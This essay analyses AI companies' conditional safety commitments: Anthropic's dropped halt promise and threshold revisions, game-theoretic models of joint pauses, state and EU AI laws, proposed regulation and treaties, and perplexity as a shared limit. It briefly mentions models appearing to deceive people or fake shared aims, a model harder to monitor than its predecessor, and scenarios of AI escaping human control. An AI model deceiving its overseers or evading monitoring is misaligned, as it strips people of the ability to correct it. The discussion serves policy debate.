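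The comparison is fair, but it leaves out some possibilities. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so loosely that it could easily meet them, and rightly rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It could have retained a promise to halt for a short, fixed period, such as three months, while outsiders examined the evidence. A company can survive a delay of that length, so the promise would have been more believable than one to stop for years. Williams and Freund themselves suggest smaller promises that would not depend on competitors, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to each safety goal or requiring the board's approval before releasing any model above a certain level.

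### Whether a lone pause would have moved others

Karnofsky believes that no leading developer would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, and Williams and Freund had also thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. Both sides accept that companies can't keep the danger low without regulation, but they disagree about what a pause would have achieved. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible signal of serious risk and could have prompted others to act, while Karnofsky expects that most people would have ignored it.

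No developer has tested this by halting alone at a threshold and waiting for a response. Companies do copy practices that require little sacrifice, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did when they followed Anthropic in adopting frameworks. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and that those companies then usually take more interest in it. thezvi worries that candidates may name a practice mainly to please Anthropic. Even if this method spreads popular practices that help rivals recruit, joining a pause would require those rivals to give up sales.

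Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of training for its next one from November to January. It said it would use the extra six weeks to move staff to safety work and build computing systems that better protect model weights. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Amodei described the delays as costly and announced them less than two weeks after Anthropic first sold shares to the public.

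Karnofsky's supporters can point out that Anthropic slowed down without a promise that forced it to. Critics can reply that if the company could delay so soon after its stock market debut, a promise to halt for a limited time was never as unrealistic as the company claimed. The delay doesn't show what a company would do at a threshold, because Amodei said no particular safety or security risk had prompted the six-week wait, and Anthropic chose when to start and how long to wait. The announcement came on 30 November, too recently to know whether other developers will follow.

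In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". The November delay is evidence that Anthropic is sometimes willing, but a promise to halt was supposed to cover the times when it is unwilling.

### Whether published goals motivate as well as a required halt

Karnofsky attributes most of the old policy's effect to its public goals, and thinks the embarrassment of missing one is still a strong incentive. If he is right, the Roadmap can have the same effect without the threat of a halt, and may work better because its goals are more specific.

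The history of ASL-3 can't show whether he is right, because Anthropic had both a public goal and the threat of a halt. Employees who worked hard on the filters may have cared about the goal, feared a delay to the next model, or both. Work on the next level lacked urgency although the threat of a halt was greater. This shows that a threat is not enough if people think the goal is out of reach, but it doesn't show that an achievable goal works just as well without a threat.

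The Roadmap has produced one encouraging result. In February Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways around its own filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the same work. It was only moderately confident of meeting the deadline of 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it completed the goal on 6 October with an automated system, which it compared with the results of bounties run from April to September.

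This is evidence that real work can follow a published goal. It is weaker evidence that the goal caused the work, because a company that sells access to its models would want to find these weaknesses anyway. Anthropic also chose the goal, wrote the test and judged the result. Since it aims for goals that are "ambitious, yet achievable", a high success rate might only show that it had chosen easy ones.

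A better test would be a goal that conflicts with the company's sales. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the October Roadmap includes a plan for a policy framework on how fast AI development should go. Writing such a framework requires little sacrifice. If Anthropic later adds a goal to slow its own research by a stated amount, and meets it while a competitor is catching up, Karnofsky's view will have much better support. Anthropic keeps an archive of past goals, including those it has significantly changed, so outsiders will be able to count those it weakened or missed.

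### Whether thresholds move as models approach them

A developer that wants to avoid a halt can leave its promise in place and move the threshold. One proposal for detecting this is the "retroactive if-then commitment", under which developers would act as though they had written their commitments several years ago. For example, someone writing in 2020 might have called for a halt if an AI system appeared to deceive people or only pretended to share its developers' aims. According to the proposal, models have since done such things or come close, so companies should stop until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards.

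The proposal is a useful check on how quickly people get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them. Its weakness is that nobody wrote the commitment in 2020. The proposal's author chose the conditions after seeing what models did, and could as easily have imagined a commitment to halt when a model passed a law exam, which turned out to be fairly harmless. People can also have good reasons to be less alarmed by a behaviour after studying it than when they had only imagined it.

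Comparing Anthropic's published policies avoids this problem. Since 2025, Anthropic has been unable to rule out that its models meet the threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapon. That threshold has the same wording in versions 3.0 and 3.4 of the policy. In the five months between those versions, the company rewrote two other thresholds, both for abilities it had not said its models had.

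The first concerns new types of weapon. In February, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help capable groups make and use one. Since May, it has had to replace the rare expertise those groups lack, so that a well-funded team would not need one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. That test is harder for a model to meet, but Anthropic also lowered the harm the weapon must be able to cause, from damage far beyond that of COVID-19 to damage comparable to it.

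The second is the threshold for AI research, which depends on a doubling of the rate of progress. In July Anthropic settled an open question by deciding that AI would not meet the threshold if it only offset a slowdown, because the threshold is meant to detect progress that keeps accelerating. In Anthropic's illustrative figures, progress normally multiplies effective compute by nine each year, so a doubled rate would multiply it by 81, fitting two years' progress into one. If a chip shortage would cut the yearly factor to three but AI tools kept it at nine, the AI would have doubled the rate, since three times three is nine, but overall progress would be no faster than before.

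That reading of the threshold's purpose is sensible, and it also makes the threshold harder to cross. However, under the July version, Anthropic's models also cross the threshold, even without any acceleration, if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

Earlier changes mostly favoured the company. In 2024 Anthropic dropped its threshold for models that copy themselves. In 2025 it narrowed its security standard just before it had to meet it, and in February 2026 it removed the lower threshold for AI research. A company that moves its thresholds to avoid reaching them would be expected to make changes like these, but so would one that first set them too low because it had never seen such models, as Anthropic says of the self-copying threshold.

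Whenever a developer changes a threshold, it could test its newest model against both the old and the new wording and publish the results. This would make the two explanations easier to tell apart. If the model crosses neither version, the change has not yet released the company from any obligation. If it crosses only the old one, the company would have to explain why it no longer considers the model's ability dangerous enough to stop for.

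## Making the conditions apply to every developer

Anthropic dropped its promise to halt because its competitors might carry on. If the same condition applied to every developer, a company that stopped would lose less, since its rivals would have to stop too. Whether companies would join such an arrangement and keep to it depends on how they rank the possible outcomes.

### A game with two developers

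Suppose two equally strong developers must each decide whether to pause or continue. Each gives every outcome a score, and higher is better. The table shows invented scores for three types of developer.

| Type of developer | Both pause | It continues alone | It pauses alone | Both continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Tempted | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Unworried | 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

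A cautious developer thinks the next models are so dangerous that, if its rival pauses, it would rather pause too than win the market with one (4 rather than 3). If its rival continues, it would rather continue than pause alone (1 rather than 0). Two cautious developers may therefore both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other. The commitment "I pause if you pause" can get them to a joint pause and keep them there, because neither gains by breaking the commitment.

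They still need some trust. If *q* is the probability that the rival pauses, pausing is worth 4*q* and continuing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), so a cautious developer pauses only if *q* is at least 50 per cent. If pausing alone scored −3 instead of 0, *q* would have to be at least 80 per cent. A company that fears being left behind for good may therefore race against a rival that also wants to stop.

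A tempted developer also prefers a joint pause to a race, but it does better by continuing, whether its rival pauses (5 rather than 4) or continues (1 rather than 0). Two tempted developers therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, and both would sign the promise and then secretly continue.

Inspection can deter cheating. Suppose the developers earn these scores every month of a 12-month pause, and an honest developer resumes work as soon as it catches the other cheating. Keeping the promise earns 48 points. Cheating for *m* months before being caught earns 5*m* + (12 − *m*), which is more than 48 only if *m* is more than 9. A developer therefore gains nothing by cheating if inspectors catch it within nine months. They have much less time if a head start of a few months gives the cheater a permanent lead.

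An unworried developer thinks the danger is small, and would rather race (a payoff of 3) than pause together (a payoff of 2). Neither a conditional promise nor perfect inspection will stop it. Others would have to change its mind or force it to stop.

### Which type the companies are

In a statement on 30 November 2026, OpenAI presented itself as a cautious developer, saying it would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than build it in a way that gives up human control. It also said that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. In the game, OpenAI would be a developer that wants to pause but doesn't know *q*.

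In September, Amodei (2026) similarly argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that coordination would let developers take time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. By "pacing" he means slower progress, with time to make each model safe, rather than a halt. Many employees seem to agree. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, more than 1,000 people at frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

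Agreement on slowing AI development does not extend to stopping it. In his second essay, Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and developers can build it safely. The last two would apply even if every rival stopped. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. If he would not, he is cautious on how fast to develop AI but closer to unworried on whether to halt it, so he might keep a joint promise to slow down but refuse one to stop.

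Others think at least one party will continue whatever the rest do. Amodei argues that voluntary commitments aren't enough, because a single company that backs out could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). InfoCom also reports that President Trump cites the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules, and has played down wider worries about AI. In this argument, China is a rival that would not slow down if the United States did.

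A company's statements are poor evidence of whether it is cautious or tempted, because a tempted developer would also claim to be cautious. The escape clauses in companies' policies don't settle the question either, since both kinds of developer would want permission to continue if a rival did. A company's sacrifices are better evidence. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced a training delay of at least six weeks, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors, at least, did not punish the short delay, but one day's trading is little evidence of what a long pause would cost.

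Even two cautious companies may not be free to agree to hold back products, because competition law restricts such agreements between rivals. Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

### What the existing arrangements require

A shared arrangement has to specify who sets the threshold, who measures whether a model has crossed it, and what happens after a breach. The table compares four arrangements on these points as of December 2026.

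| Arrangement | Status | Who sets the thresholds | Who measures | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Voluntary | Each company | Each company, with outside testers where it sees fit | Bad publicity |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 | A voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, which is binding | Each company, for risks that the code lists | Each company, often with outside testers; the European Commission can also test models | Under the Act, fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and possible withdrawal of the model |
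| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Each company | Each company | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Each company | Each company | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

The Seoul commitments have the strictest wording. Companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. Sixteen companies agreed in May 2024 and four more joined later, but by December 2025 METR listed only twelve companies with published policies. Because there were no inspections or penalties, the commitments could hold only among cautious developers.

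California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, written while SB 53 was still a bill, lists the bill's other main requirements: disclosing risk analyses, reporting safety incidents within 15 days and protecting whistleblowers. The RAISE Act requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

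Laws of this kind turn a company's own promise into a legal duty, but the company decides how much to promise and may later change the promise. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to halt. The law allows a developer to rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons. thezvi reports that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He worries that companies will write one document for the law and another that they actually use.

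The fines are too small to make a developer halt. In the previous section's example, halting cost the developer $3 billion, so a $1 million fine would not have made it stop. Publication still helps cautious developers, because they can see what safeguards their rivals claim to have, and a rival that lies about them breaks the law.

A stronger law would set both the condition and the required response, so that a company couldn't avoid its obligations by rewriting its own policy. New York came close in June 2025, when its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned releasing any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

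The European Union's AI Act sets one condition itself, the amount of computing that brings a model under its rules on systemic risk. Meeting that condition automatically obliges a company to assess and reduce the risks, but not to stop development. Since August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. This power covers companies that never signed the code, such as Meta, because the Act applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU.

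### Giving someone the power to say no

The United States has no federal law of this kind, but several groups have proposed one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework in which CAISI, a testing centre in the Department of Commerce, would have to evaluate every frontier model before its release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The paper concludes that the rule would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up. Even a well-staffed agency would sometimes be late. The laboratory trial with 153 novices, for example, took almost eight months from first session to results, and few developers would accept a deadline that long.

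Draft bills from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, provide for independent verification organisations, according to Third Way's *Check Before Launch: The Case for Mandatory Frontier AI Vetting*. Private verifiers could make it possible to test more models in time. But if developers choose and pay the verifiers, one that often refuses approval will lose customers.

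Amodei's essay of 30 November outlines a law that would settle all three questions. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes its five parts.

1. Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks whenever they began to train it or use it internally, as well as at release, and report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
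3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next ones, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. The government would block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds.

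The fifth part is an if-then commitment that no company could withdraw. But Amodei doesn't propose values for the thresholds, so nobody can yet tell whether the commitment would stop anything. The waiting period is more concrete and doesn't depend on a test of danger, although someone would still have to decide which models are "much more capable". The waiting period would give people time to study a model before it helped build its successor.

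Anthropic is trying out parts of this plan, including a 14-day wait. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The difference between 14 days and 90 makes sense for a cautious developer in the game, which will accept a longer delay if its rivals must accept it too. But a tempted developer that wanted to slow its rivals more than itself might make the same proposal.

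thezvi supports the plan but doubts that it has enough force. Developers already test their models, he points out, and a determined company could write a risk report that meets the legal requirements and reveals little. He also says companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic's redactions from METR's report on the pace of its research are an example. Regulators who inspect banks see commercial secrets too, so a law could require full access and punish evaluators who leak what they learn.

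Other proposals use thresholds to trigger something other than a block. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes setting thresholds for when the automation of AI research becomes dangerous, and giving companies incentives to redirect their resources if one is exceeded. Incentives would restrict companies less than a block if the alarm proved false, but they must be very large to sway a company that believes it is about to win the market.

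Some critics think pacing is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. A ban avoids arguments about whether safeguards are good enough, which helps if no known safeguard would work. Officials would still have to measure whether a model was superintelligent, preferably before developers finished building it.

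### A treaty that takes effect later

The conditional AI safety treaty, which campaigners proposed in late 2024, would apply the same idea to countries. Its members, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once their public AI safety institutes decided that AI had come too close to escaping human control. Until then, developers could carry on as before.

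As with companies' if-then commitments, governments could sign even if they disagreed about when the danger would come. Critics object that countries would race until they were close to the danger and hope to stop there. They have a point, because the institutes would need a buffer large enough to cover the time governments take to recognise the danger and enforce a halt.

After the halt, a company could still train a general model if it showed a regulator that the chance of losing control was below a limit, for example 0.002 per cent (1 in 50,000) a year. The proposal takes this figure from nuclear reactors. Nobody could demonstrate such a low rate from experience, because by a standard rule of thumb, ruling out a higher rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about 150,000 years of operation without an accident, for instance 1,000 similar models running for 150 years each. Nuclear engineers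 instead calculate how known parts might fail and combine the results. AI developers have no comparable account of how a model might escape control, so a regulator would end up judging an argument, as with any other safety case for AI.

Members would also have to check one another. Large training runs need many specialised chips, so researchers who have drafted such agreements propose to locate the chips and monitor them. If an agreement halted only training, companies might keep stockpiling chips, a problem that *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* lists among its open questions. If stocks of chips kept growing as fast as training compute has, the first training run after a one-year halt could be more than four times as large as the last one before it, and that jump would undo some of the caution gained from the halt.

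### Perplexity as a shared measure

Companies that want a common threshold first need a common way to measure their models. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed one on 22 November. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. A model reads a text in short pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. If the tokens that actually came next had probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, then

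log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

and perplexity is *e* raised to that number. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as uncertain as someone guessing the result of a coin toss. Lower scores are better.

OpenAI measures log-perplexity on its own unpublished computer code. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the figures in the second column below. The other two columns are conversions of those figures, assuming natural logarithms, and the last column is a geometric average.

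| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The model that began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further major abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone he suggests is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he hopes this first limit will lead to a framework of several successive limits.

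Perplexity has two advantages as a trigger. Unlike the amount of computing used in training, it reflects better algorithms as well as more computing power. Developers can also estimate it before they build a model. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's score on the company's internal code from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. A company could therefore know before it started training, when stopping costs least, that a planned model would cross the limit.

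But a predicted score doesn't show what the model will be able to do. Pachocki says nobody could have foreseen which abilities would appear at which level, and that he doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) describes this range as an extrapolation, not the limit he wants companies to adopt.

Perplexity also misses much of what makes a model capable. It measures pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning and let it reason in writing before it answers, and neither necessarily lowers its perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Over nearly the same period, METR's time horizon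 for OpenAI's models rose about fortyfold. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, scored better than GPT-5.2. A limit set between those two scores would have blocked GPT-4.5 and permitted the more capable GPT-5.2.

Scores from different companies aren't comparable yet. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total of 200 in the formula before dividing by *n*. If one company's software splits the page into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but scores would still depend on training data, because a model that has read more computer code will predict code better without being more capable in general. An outside body could test every model on the same secret collection of many kinds of text, but it would have to keep that collection out of everyone's training data.

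PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind say a low perplexity score doesn't prove that a model is accurate. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by thezvi, calls perplexity a natural metric to track and limit, and hopes other companies will publish their scores. thezvi thinks a company's successive scores would be useful even before anyone could compare companies. That is reasonable for spotting a sudden acceleration, but scores that can't be compared across companies would not support a common limit.

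OpenAI adopted the idea as company policy in its statement of 30 November. It proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, with the requirement at the first threshold focusing on whether people can monitor the model. This requirement is demanding for OpenAI itself, whose own tests showed that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The statement doesn't give a value for the first threshold, name anyone to check the scores or specify a penalty. Rivals in the game can learn from it that OpenAI would like a joint pause, but they don't yet have a promise they could accept or test.

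### Thresholds that go out of date

Opponents of fixed thresholds point out that AI changes faster than law. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, the government still had not settled on how to define the incidents companies must report.

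A fixed compute threshold can quickly become outdated. SB 53, for example, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, then two years after the law took effect a developer could match a model at that threshold with an eighth of the calculations, and the law would not cover the new model.

Legislators can respond by writing the procedure into law and letting an agency set the threshold. The European Commission can already change its compute threshold without a new act of parliament, and Amodei wants an agency to set capability thresholds. This is better than a fixed number, but the agency could also loosen a threshold under pressure from companies or politicians. The law could let stricter thresholds take effect at once and delay weaker ones by six months, as the previous section suggested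 for companies' own policies.

### Rules that favour the leaders

HotAir's opinion piece *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) accuses Amodei of seeking rules that would put his allies in charge of the industry. It argues that the organisations most likely to supply auditors have financial and personal ties to Anthropic, its founders and its investors. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that critics of the September essay had also questioned whether tighter regulation would restrict competition.

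Safety rules can favour large companies without any plot. If the safeguards for a threshold cost $500 million, they take 1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion and a quarter of the revenue of one that earns $2 billion. The smaller company may give up, and its customers will go to the larger one. (The figures are invented.)

Amodei replies that the law should cover only frontier companies, and that complying with it should not protect them from lawsuits. This protects small firms that build ordinary products, but it does less for a challenger about to reach the frontier, which would face the full cost of complying just as it began to compete. A government could share its testing facilities with such companies, but it shouldn't exempt them, because a dangerous model is no safer when a small company builds it.

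Whatever Amodei's motives are, the government could address HotAir's complaint about auditors by employing AI evaluators itself, as it does bank supervisors. If it licenses private evaluators instead, it could assign them to companies, pay them from a fee on the whole industry, and exclude anyone who owns shares in a developer or has close family working there. These rules would also make Anthropic's rivals more likely to believe evaluators who report that Anthropic has slowed down.

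### Countries that stay out

A law in one country can't stop developers in another. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose American developers bring out two much more capable generations a year and wait 60 to 90 days after each. If each day of waiting delayed progress by a full day, they would lose four to six months a year, and a six-month lead would last 12 to 18 months. The real loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep using older models while they waited.

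Amodei would protect the American lead by slowing China. He wants the United States to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, stop people in China from using data centres remotely, and better protect model weights and research secrets. If these measures worked, American companies could wait longer without losing the lead. thezvi thinks the lead is already large enough for reasonable precautions.

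The harder question is whether China's government is cautious, tempted or unworried. If it fears losing control of AI as much as Amodei does, a joint slowdown is possible and the main task is to build trust. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China on safety, and he welcomes the incident hotline that the two governments are setting up. But this coordination partly conflicts with the export controls in his plan. The controls make racing less attractive to China, but they may also convince its leaders that an American offer to slow down together is a way of keeping China behind. If they believed this, they would see less reason to let foreign inspectors count China's chips.
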